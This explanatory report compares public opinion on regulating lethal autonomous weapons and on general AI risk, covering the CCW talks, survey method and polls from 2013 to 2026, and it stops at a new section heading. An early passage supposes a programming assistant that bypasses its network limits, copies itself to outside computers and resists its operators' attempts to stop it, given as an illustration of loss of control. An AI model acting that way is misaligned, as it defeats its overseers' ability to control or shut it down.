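# Public attitudes toward regulating lethal autonomous weapons and general AI risks

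## What is being regulated and how opinion about it is measured

Lethal autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Critics call them killer robots, while diplomats, who have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, call them LAWS. A more recent discussion concerns powerful AI systems in general, whatever their use, and the possibility that people will misuse them or lose control of them. Pollsters have asked the public about both, but usually in separate surveys and in different words, which makes it hard to tell whether people want one regulated more than the other. Much of the difficulty comes from differences in what exactly respondents were asked to consider.

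### Two subjects that overlap

A weapon is autonomous if it, rather than a person, makes the final selection of a target. A drone whose pilot picks the target and fires doesn't qualify, even if it has advanced navigation software. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes the usual mechanism: sensors register heat, shape, movement or speed, software compares the readings with a stored target profile, and a match leads to an attack. The person who switched the weapon on may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that none of this strictly requires AI.

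On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and an on-board computer with image-recognition software then appears to have picked the specific target, probably a group of propane tanks.

General AI risk is the risk of harm from powerful AI systems through loss of control, misuse or failure, whether or not a weapon is involved. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model as a programming assistant. During a long task, the model bypasses the limits on its network access, copies itself to outside computers and keeps working after its operators try to stop it. Existential risk is the part of general AI risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The programming assistant would fall into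 this category only if nobody could ever regain control of it.

If that same model commanded a fleet of armed drones and chose the targets, it would be both an autonomous weapon and a general AI risk. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has also linked the two subjects. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes a statement in which the ICRC argued that weapons rules had become more urgent because AI systems were showing a potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

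Diplomats have had to define the boundary more precisely. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) characterized such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if an operator sets the parameters of the target or if it can be used without killing anyone. When the talks reached their final text in September 2026, the chair put on record how delegations were to read it. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A weapon that picks objects out of a class of targets falls within the characterization. He contrasted this with targeting a particular formation that personnel have identified themselves. Lawyers could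 argue the Zaporizhzhia case either way, because the operators chose the gas station and the software chose the tanks. A single survey sentence about "weapons that attack without human intervention" doesn't tell respondents how to draw these distinctions.

### The weapons talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block or weaken a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they asked the group for "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding.

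The group's report followed on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the characterization, the report contains a requirement of human control and judgment and measures on accountability. AFP, in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), counted 128 countries supporting the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability and explainability, and the group dropped them to reach consensus.

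Campaigners wanted more than a text of uncertain status. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC takes a similar position. Neither wants to ban all autonomous weapons, though a poll question about "banning killer robots" can easily give that impression. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument, with 163 states in favour according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Assembly resolutions pass by vote and do not bind states, so a large majority there cannot overcome an objection in Geneva.

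The objections came at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia held up the first day by contesting the agenda, and that the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. A compromise emerged at 4:30 on the Saturday morning. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol among the options. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", though some press accounts still referred to formal negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

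As of December 2026, the general law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, the CCW has no protocol devoted to them, and whether any future instrument will be legally binding is undecided. Russia, one of the states resisting binding rules, told the preparatory meeting that existing humanitarian law already fully applies to the weapons and that they have big advantages. According to ThePrint, supporters of new rules reply that existing law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines, which leaves a gap in accountability.

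### Proposals for powerful AI

Proposals to regulate AI in general have no counterpart to the Geneva text. Their best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the AI company OpenAI, proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* that a similar authority should have the power to inspect, audit and restrict projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. The analogy is imperfect because a trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, so inspectors cannot track it by weight as they can uranium.

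Other proposals go further. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks). The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it.

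Governments have created forums more readily than limits. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both confined to non-military matters, so the UN also handles autonomous weapons and general AI risks separately. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for faster action on AI as a whole, including independent verification, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports. The same month the United States announced a dialogue with China after a summit of the two presidents. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while the Chinese statement uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Survey writers face the same choice of term, which matters because "AI" also covers tools such as spam filters.

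### Public conscience as a legal argument

In most policy fields, public opinion matters because politicians want votes. In the debate about weapons, it also matters because of the Martens clause in the law of war, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the modern version, in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". The United States, Israel and India are not parties to that protocol, but the preamble of the CCW also contains the clause.

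Campaigners argue that the Martens Clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them, and that if these weapons offend the public conscience, that matters legally as well as morally. Human Rights Watch made this argument at length in its 2018 report *Heed the Call*, using opinion surveys as part of its evidence.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps to interpret other rules. The International Court of Justice affirmed the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not find those weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Second, scholars dispute whether polls measure conscience at all. No such clause exists for general AI risk. Public support for limits on powerful AI carries political weight, and the 2025 statement would make public support a condition for going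 ahead, but no law makes it a legal standard.

### Object and frame

The object of regulation is what a proposed rule applies to. The frame is the reason or context someone gives for the proposal, which can change while the proposal stays the same. The two are easy to confuse because people usually cite dignity and moral red lines when discussing weapons, and extinction when discussing powerful AI. People sometimes give other reasons, however. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organization's Verity Coyle spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons when arguing for a weapons treaty. Türk, speaking about AI in general, mentioned existential risk but also worried about the near-unlimited power of a "handful of men".

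Four invented survey questions show the difference. Each consists of a reason followed by a proposal.

| Object | Reason: life and death | Reason: loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | "Decisions over life and death should stay with people. Do you support or oppose a treaty limiting autonomous weapons?" | "Humanity could permanently lose control of AI. Do you support or oppose a treaty limiting autonomous weapons?" |
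| Powerful AI | "Decisions over life and death should stay with people. Do you support or oppose a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems?" | "Humanity could permanently lose control of AI. Do you support or oppose a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems?" |

Each row of the table shows one object under different frames, or reasons for regulating it, and each column shows different objects under the same frame. Suppose support for limits on weapons is 70% with the life-and-death reason and 66% with the loss-of-control reason, while support for limits on powerful AI is 58% and 62%. Support is then 12 points higher for weapons with the first reason but only 4 points higher with the second, so how much more the public wants weapons regulated depends on the reason offered.

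Comparing separate polls usually means comparing opposite corners of such a table. For example, one firm asks about weapons and morality, and another asks about AI and catastrophe. In the invented figures, those corners are 70% and 62%. The 8-point difference combines a 12-point drop from changing the object with a 4-point rise from changing the reason, but those components can't be worked out from the two corner figures alone. Real polls also differ in other ways, such as using "ban" in one question and "regulate" in the other, or covering different countries and years.

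Even when two questions differ only in what would be regulated, a difference in the answers can have several causes. Respondents may find a weapons treaty easier to picture, or believe that it would cost them less, and the four questions cannot distinguish between such explanations.

### What a survey percentage contains

Suppose a survey gives each respondent one of the four questions at random. This random assignment makes the survey an experiment. It makes the four groups roughly alike in traits such as age and views on war, so a difference in support larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is about 6 points, well below the invented 12-point gap. It is harder to tell whether the gap changes with the reason given, because that comparison combines the errors of all four groups. The change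 here is 8 points (12 minus 4), and its margin of error is slightly above 8. Studies of ordinary size can thus find that an object matters and still be unable to tell whether it matters more with one reason than with another.

Random assignment does not make a survey's respondents representative of the population. Many online surveys draw on opt-in panels, pools of volunteers who answer questionnaires, usually for small rewards. The survey firm then weights the answers so that traits such as age, sex and education match the population. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, and people who enjoy online questionnaires may well be more comfortable with technology than the general population. An experiment on such a panel can reliably measure how support differs between two wordings among the people who took part, while the level of support, say 70%, is off by an unknown amount. A random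 sample of the population gives a better estimate of the level, although refusals make it less reliable too.

"Don't know" answers also need attention, particularly on subjects most people have thought little about. If 45% support a treaty, 25% oppose it and 30% don't know, support is 45% of all respondents but 64% of those with an opinion, and both figures appear in headlines. When a questionnaire has no "don't know" option, many undecided people pick a side on the spot. A difference in measured support between regulating autonomous weapons and regulating general AI risks may therefore mainly reflect how familiar people are with each subject.

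Lastly, people readily agree with proposals that sound sensible and have no stated drawbacks. This is partly because respondents tend to answer "yes" or "support" whatever the topic, but more because the questions leave the drawbacks out. Hardly anyone objects to "international rules to keep AI safe". Fewer may agree if they are also told that rival countries might cheat, that new medicines might arrive later or that their own soldiers would face greater danger. Drawbacks of this kind divided the governments in Geneva. Türkiye, for example, put on record that nothing in the September report should hinder legitimate research, development and industrial activity. Public consultation surveys address the omission by giving respondents a briefing and arguments for and against before asking for a recommendation, and conjoint experiments include drawbacks among the features that vary between proposals.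 A poll question that mentions no drawbacks measures whether people like the aim, but it is weak evidence of what they would give up for it.

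## Polls that ask about one subject at a time

Much of the polling on autonomous weapons and on AI in general comes from organizations that campaign for rules, and nearly all of it finds majority support for some kind of limit. Those majorities range from barely half to about nine in ten. Polls on general AI alone cover that range, so the difference in subject cannot be the only reason the majorities vary.

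### Autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2021

*US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, by the University of Massachusetts political scientist Charli Carpenter, reports one of the earliest surveys, which the polling firm YouGov conducted among Americans in May 2013. Carpenter first explained that people pilot drones remotely, whereas several nations were developing robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire without a human in the loop. 55% of respondents opposed this trend (39% strongly), 26% favoured it and 18% were not sure. She then described a campaign for a global treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life", which 53% supported, 19% opposed and 28% were unsure about.

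About as many respondents supported the campaign as opposed the weapons, but among those who gave an opinion, 74% supported the campaign and 68% opposed the weapons. More people were unsure about the campaign than about the weapons, and this was mostly matched by a smaller share on the other side, since 26% favoured the weapons but only 19% opposed the campaign. People may have hesitated about the campaigners, about treaties or about whether rivals would comply, and two questions are not enough to separate these doubts. Carpenter also used the campaign's term "killer robots" for some respondents and "fully autonomous weapons" for others, so her totals average over both. Neither question mentioned a military advantage, and another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, later took that omission as the starting point for an experiment.

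Three surveys by the market research company Ipsos allow a comparison over time. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned at least the last two. In January 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 24% did not and 19% were unsure. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reports 61% opposition and 22% support among 18,795 adults questioned in late 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports 61% opposition and 21% support in 28 countries, based on interviews between November 2020 and January 2021. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, gives 62% opposition for that last survey, a negligible difference, and nearly 19,000 respondents instead of 20,505.

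Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. It then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. The definition is careful for a poll, but it opens with a hint that the weapons raise legal and moral problems, and it leaves out every reason a government might want them. Ipsos also didn't propose a rule. Someone who opposes the use of these weapons may still doubt that a treaty would work, or may want their own country to develop them in case others do. When Human Rights Watch announced the 2018 results, it wrote in its first sentence that people opposed the "development" of the weapons, which Ipsos had not asked about.

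It is uncertain how much opposition really rose between 2017 and 2018. The three countries added in 2018 (Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands) averaged about 61% opposition, so their addition does not explain the increase. A change in wording might explain part of it. Human Rights Watch wrote that the 2018 question was a slight revision of the earlier one, while Ipsos maintains that all three surveys used the same text. The changes in individual countries are also suspiciously large. In less than two years, opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. No war, scandal or comparable event involving autonomous weapons happened in those countries at the time, so changes in who joined the online panels seem at least as likely a cause as real shifts in opinion. Total opposition barely changed between 2018 and the third survey, which suggests that it stood near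 60% by the end of the decade.

The international average also hides large differences between countries. In 2018 India was the exception, with 50% in support and 37% opposed, and by the third survey Indian support had reached 56%. Israelis divided evenly, at 41% each. In the United States 52% were opposed and 24% in support. Both figures were lower in Japan, at 48% and 14%, because nearly four in ten respondents took neither side. Brazil had a similar level of opposition to Japan, 46%, but much higher support, 36%. Ipsos warns that in ten of the 26 countries, including India and China, its online sample represented the more affluent and connected part of the population.

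In October 2019 another poll from the same campaign, conducted by YouGov, asked people in ten European countries whether their country should "work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". According to Human Rights Watch (2019), 73% answered yes, 13% no, and 14% were unsure or preferred not to say. Support ranged from 81% in Ireland to 60% in Finland, where 28% did not know. In the six countries that Ipsos had also surveyed a year earlier (Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain), opposition to the weapons averaged 67% in the Ipsos survey and support for working towards a ban averaged 75% in the YouGov one. It would be odd if more people wanted a ban than opposed the weapons. But the two firms used different panels, and YouGov's question did not explain the weapons, so some respondents may have reacted mainly to the word "lethal" or to the appealing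 idea of their country working towards something. In Germany the order was reversed, with 72% opposed to the weapons and 69% in favour of working towards a ban.

### The reasons opponents gave

Ipsos asked those who opposed the weapons what concerned them, and let them choose several items from a list. In 2018, 66% chose the statement that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 54% thought the weapons would be unaccountable, 45% worried about technical failures, 21% about illegality and 10% about expense. (The second half of the country table gives 48% for accountability, but this looks like a misprint, because the country figures average about 53% when weighted by the number of opponents in each.) Two years later the order was the same, with 66% again choosing the moral line, 53% accountability, 42% technical failures and 24% illegality.

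The 66% figure, which campaigners often cite as proof that the public rejects these weapons on principle, is evidence for that view, and its stability over two surveys strengthens it. But it covers only opponents, and two thirds of 61% is about 40% of everyone Ipsos interviewed. People could also choose both the moral objection and technical failures, and the totals do not show how many would drop their opposition if the failures stopped. In Great Britain, 77% of opponents chose the moral objection and 60% chose technical failures, compared with 85% and 26% in France, so British opponents more often held both objections.

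The third qualification is that Ipsos gave opponents a list of the campaign's usual arguments to choose from, with no item about losing control of AI, wars starting by accident or machines threatening humanity. A respondent with such fears could only choose "technical failures" or "something else", which 9% did. We therefore can't tell from these polls whether people oppose autonomous weapons and fear powerful AI for different reasons.

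### Polls during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American interest in the subject revived in 2026 because of a contract dispute. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a deadline to widen the military's access to them or lose a $200 million contract. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) recounts that the company still refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and designated the company a supply chain risk. Military Times' *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. His objection concerned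 the current state of the technology, so it differs from the view that machines should never decide to kill, however reliable they are.

Polls taken during the dispute found support for both objections. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) questioned 1,976 American adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. It found that 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. 75% considered AI not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight. Many respondents must have agreed with both statements, including some who would drop the second once they considered AI reliable enough.

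Morning Consult also asked what the United States should do with AI-controlled weapons. Only 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, while 49% wanted to research them without deploying them and 13% opposed even research. In total, 62% opposed deployment, fewer than the 79% who wanted a human to decide. Among Republicans, 35% supported deployment and 81% wanted a human to make every final decision, so at least 16% of Republicans held both views. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have understood "AI-controlled" to include weapons that wait for a person's approval. A definition like the one in the Ipsos surveys would have reduced this ambiguity.

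Morning Consult asked whether the country should research and develop autonomous weapons, even if it chose not to deploy them, in order to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it. With that reason included in the question, 71% agreed. Campaigners for a ban on development therefore cannot count on the support of everyone who opposes using the weapons.

A second Morning Consult poll shows how much measured support for human control of lethal force depends on whether respondents express it by answering yes or no. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, paid for the poll and fielded it on 6–8 March among 2,200 adults. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that the group's president and a vice president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the action against Anthropic.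 The full results are in *National Tracking Poll* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In the poll, 75% agreed and 11% disagreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. On the next question, whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a human life, 57% said no and 29% said yes. On each question, 14% were unsure.

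The share willing to let machines decide rose from 11% to 29% between two consecutive questions. To take that position, people had to disagree with a sensible-sounding statement in the first question but only had to agree with a statement in the second. The word "ever" may also have contributed, because a respondent can want human judgment as a rule and still imagine an exception. Smaller changes in wording had no such effect. Support for requiring a human operator to approve lethal force was 72% in one version and 73% in another that used the phrase "U.S. military policy should require".

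Democrats and Republicans no longer agreed when pollsters asked about the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth. Change Research told 1,541 registered voters about Anthropic's limits and about Hegseth's position that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth, and 21% were not sure. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Two weeks earlier, equal shares of both parties had wanted a human to make the final decision. The question was now about whether a company may refuse the government, and about loyalty to an administration. Some of the Trump voters whose comments Change Research printed argued that a supplier who has taken the money should not tell the buyer how to use the product.

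Other polls on the dispute also measured views about companies and the state more than views about weapons, so none of their percentages measures support for a rule on autonomous weapons. Demand Progress (2026), a progressive advocacy group, found that 53% of likely voters opposed letting the government compel unrestricted military access to AI. In Morning Consult's February survey, 53% thought companies should be free to restrict such uses and 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. In the March survey, 41% wanted the government to negotiate limits with a company that refuses, 12% wanted to force the company to comply, 16% wanted to ban it from doing business in the country, and 31% were unsure, about twice the share who were unsure about human approval of lethal force.

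Many respondents had heard little of the news. In February, 56% of adults had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 12% had heard "a lot". Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports that in a YouGov poll for the Institute for Global Affairs seven months later, only 8% had heard a lot about the United States using AI to help select targets in its war with Iran. (The magazine also says almost two thirds had heard "only a little" and four in ten "nothing at all", but these shares cannot both be right because they add up to more than 100%.) Evidently, a large majority can favor human control even when the public knows little about what the military is doing.

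### Regulating AI in general

The first polls on general AI regulation also surveyed a public that knew little about the subject. In April 2017 Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans 39 questions about AI. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017), a commentary by a lawyer who writes on the subject, reports that 71% supported national regulation and 67% international regulation, with only 4% and 5% strongly opposed. Yet 21% had heard nothing at all about AI and another 27% not much. Half of the sample agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, but the question used an agree-or-disagree format, which makes assent easy. Scherer thought the support for regulation was broad but shallow, and expected it to be volatile.

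By 2025 pollsters were asking about more advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in early October 2025, the same month it published its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes how participants received short explanations of the key terms and answered questions about benefits as well as risks. About 64% either wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI or wanted developers to wait for proof that people can control it safely. The same share favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. For expert-level AI, a step below superhuman, 40% wanted development halted until it is proven safe and 17% wanted it never developed. Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

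The survey's most quoted figure is the 73% who favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development, against 12% opposed to strong regulation. Because the phrase combines speed with regulation, someone who wants strict rules but also wants new medicines soon has no good way to answer, and the 73% doesn't show how many people would accept either one without the other. The explanations given to participants make the answers better informed than those of 2017, although an organization with a position on the question wrote them. Among the reasons not to develop advanced AI, those concerning human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power ranked highest. Extinction was a listed reason in this survey, but it was not on the list given to opponents of autonomous weapons.

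It is less clear whether Americans want to work with other countries on AI regulation. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, drawing them at random from the national voter file and reaching most of them by telephone, a better basis than an opt-in panel. Nearly eight in ten considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. But respondents split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently, a tie given the 3-point margin of error. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently.

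Two thirds of Americans supported international regulation in 2017 and only half wanted coordination in 2026, but the two questions offered different choices. In 2017 respondents could support both international and national rules, and most did. Fox asked them to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. A third poll, a month after Fox's, asked only whether people supported or opposed coordination with allies, and 55% supported it while 26% opposed it. Democrats were 6 points more favourable than Republicans in that poll, compared with roughly 20 points in Fox's. Offering independence as the alternative apparently brought out a party division that the plain question about allies left mostly hidden, though "allies" is also a friendlier word than "other countries".

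None of these questions mentions a treaty, so respondents could not accept or reject an international agreement on powerful AI that included inspections, sanctions or obligations on their own country. Pollsters have asked about a treaty or an international ban on autonomous weapons since 2013.

### The AI Policy Institute's wording test

The poll with the question about allies comes from the AI Policy Institute, an American organization that studies public opinion on advanced AI. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and deliberately asked about oversight in eight different ways. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) emphasizes that a majority favored oversight every time, with support between 59% and 78%. The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and the lowest from a question about federal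 national-security testing of the most capable models.

These results are persuasive evidence that most voters want some oversight, because many of the questions included the main counterargument or a rival option. They are harder to interpret as a measure of how wording affects support, since the policies changed along with the wording. National-security testing, at 59%, and mandatory safety testing before release, at 71%, differ in the reason for the tests, whether they are compulsory and when they take place. The questions about a formal review before release are a closer match. Some 65% supported the review when it was presented alone, and 68% chose it when the alternative was a light-touch approach and the review was compared to the one for new drugs. The change in question format and the drug comparison together made a difference of at most 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

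The institute's cleanest test concerns local data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The institute asked voters to choose between a ban and one of two alternatives, with the ban worded identically each time. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% the alternative. When the alternative was to allow them with safety requirements and job protections, 38% chose the ban, 19 points fewer, and 47% chose the alternative.

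The same pattern was stronger for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, which would last until research proves such systems safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. About a fifth of voters prefer the ban to every other option offered, and another two fifths would choose it over having no rules, so a headline could accurately report either number.

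In the same survey, 82% agreed with a statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. This is close in substance to the temporary ban, which also stops development until it is shown to be safe. Some of the difference in support arises because "smarter than humans" is a narrower category than "more powerful than today's". Much of the rest must come from the form of the question. To choose the ban, people had to turn down standards that would let development continue, and agreeing with the statement required no such choice.

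### A year of alarm

General AI risk was much more prominent in the autumn of 2026, after former and current Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone and Amodei had called for slower AI development. Several polls from that autumn found fairly similar levels of concern. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that in that poll 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, an AP-NORC poll described in Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*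 (2026) found that 64% of Americans held the view in the title.

People also worried about harms other than extinction, possibly more than about extinction itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% named humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents doing harm. People use autonomous weapons against other people, so some of the 52% may have had weapons in mind.

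Polls differ on what people want done about the danger. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac gave people four options on the pace of development, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded in September that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

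Support for some kind of halt was 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey, 63% and 21% in the AI Policy Institute's two pairings, 48% in Politico's poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's. The proposals differ, but all of them would stop the development of more capable systems, at least for a time. Opinion is unlikely to have swung this far within a year, least of all in the about two weeks between the last two polls, and fewer people choose a halt when the middle option is more respectable.

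Quinnipiac also mentioned a drawback in one question. Asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% opposed. This suggests that support doesn't always fall sharply when people hear about a drawback. But most of the public already thinks AI is moving too fast, so slower development is hardly a drawback to them. Mentioning a loss of jobs or of military advantage to China would test their support harder. Experiments that randomly vary what people are told about drawbacks can measure the effect properly.

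### Why one percentage cannot be subtracted from another

The table below compares the main questions on the two subjects. "Unsure" includes people who gave no answer, and a dash marks wording or a figure missing from the cited source.

| Source | Object | Proposal or question | Level | Cost or counterargument | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, US, 2013 | Autonomous weapons | Campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement | International | No | 53% | 28% |
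| Ipsos, 26 countries, 2018 | Autonomous weapons | None (61% oppose use in war) | None | No | – | 17% |
| Human Rights Watch, 10 European countries, 2019 | Autonomous weapons | Own country works towards a ban | International | No | 73% | 14% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, US, March 2026 | AI-powered military systems | Human operator must approve lethal force | National | No | 72% | 15% |
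| Scherer, US, 2017 | AI | Regulation | International | – | 67% | – |
| Scherer, US, 2017 | AI | Regulation | National | – | 71% | 15% |
| Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | Advanced AI | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | Unspecified | Slower pace | 73% | – |
| Fox News, US, May 2026 | AI | Coordinate with other countries, not act independently | International | No | 51% | About 0% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | Advanced AI | Mandatory standards, not no regulation | National | Counterargument | 78% | 14% |
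| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | AI more powerful than today's | Temporary ban, not mandatory standards | National | Counterargument | 21% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | AI | Coordinate with allies on standards | International | – | 55% | 19% |
| The Blaze, US, September 2026 | AI | Pause development, not continue | Unspecified | – | 48% | 22% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | AI companies | Independent safety standards | National | Slower development | 86% | 5% |

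In the rows on international action, someone could choose a pair of polls to show that either subject has more support. The 73% support for a European ban on autonomous weapons is 22 points higher than the 51% support for coordination on AI in Fox's poll. But the 53% support for the treaty campaign in Carpenter's poll is 14 points lower than the 67% support for international AI regulation in Morning Consult's 2017 poll.

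In the first pair, the 2019 poll asked Europeans about a goal their country might work towards and left 14% undecided, while the 2026 poll asked Americans to choose between two policies and left nobody undecided. Both polls in the second pair were conducted in the United States, but they were four years apart, and one asked about a campaign by citizen groups while the other asked about regulation itself. The large share of unsure respondents in Carpenter's survey considerably lowers her figure. The AI Policy Institute's data centre test suggests how much such differences can matter, since changing only the alternative offered shifted support by 19 points, nearly as much as the gap in the first pair.

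The two best-matched polls are both American, date from the spring of 2026, and ask whether people support or oppose a single national requirement. In March, 72% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force, and 13% were opposed. In June, 71% supported mandatory safety testing of AI before release, and 13% were opposed. On these figures, the public wants the two regulated equally.

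But although the questions are similar in form, the remedies demand very different things. Requiring human approval would make the military do what it claims to do already. Mother Jones quotes Hegseth telling the Senate in May that "humans make decisions". Pre-release testing would be a new obligation on companies and could delay their products. If people support a demanding rule on AI as much as an easy rule on weapons, they might support AI regulation more when the demands are equal. Or they may think human approval is a weak measure and want the weapons banned instead, in which case the 72% understates their wish for regulation. The percentages could also be equal if the public cares more about weapons but thinks safety testing is an obvious good, as with cars or medicines.

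Matching also leaves the samples different. The March survey covered all adults, while the June survey covered likely voters, who tend to be older. In the June survey, concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In the last Ipsos survey, opposition to autonomous weapons also increased with age, from 54% of those under 35 to 69% of those aged 50 to 74. Asking the same people about both subjects, as the University of Maryland has done, removes at least this difference.

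## Surveys that put both subjects to the same respondents

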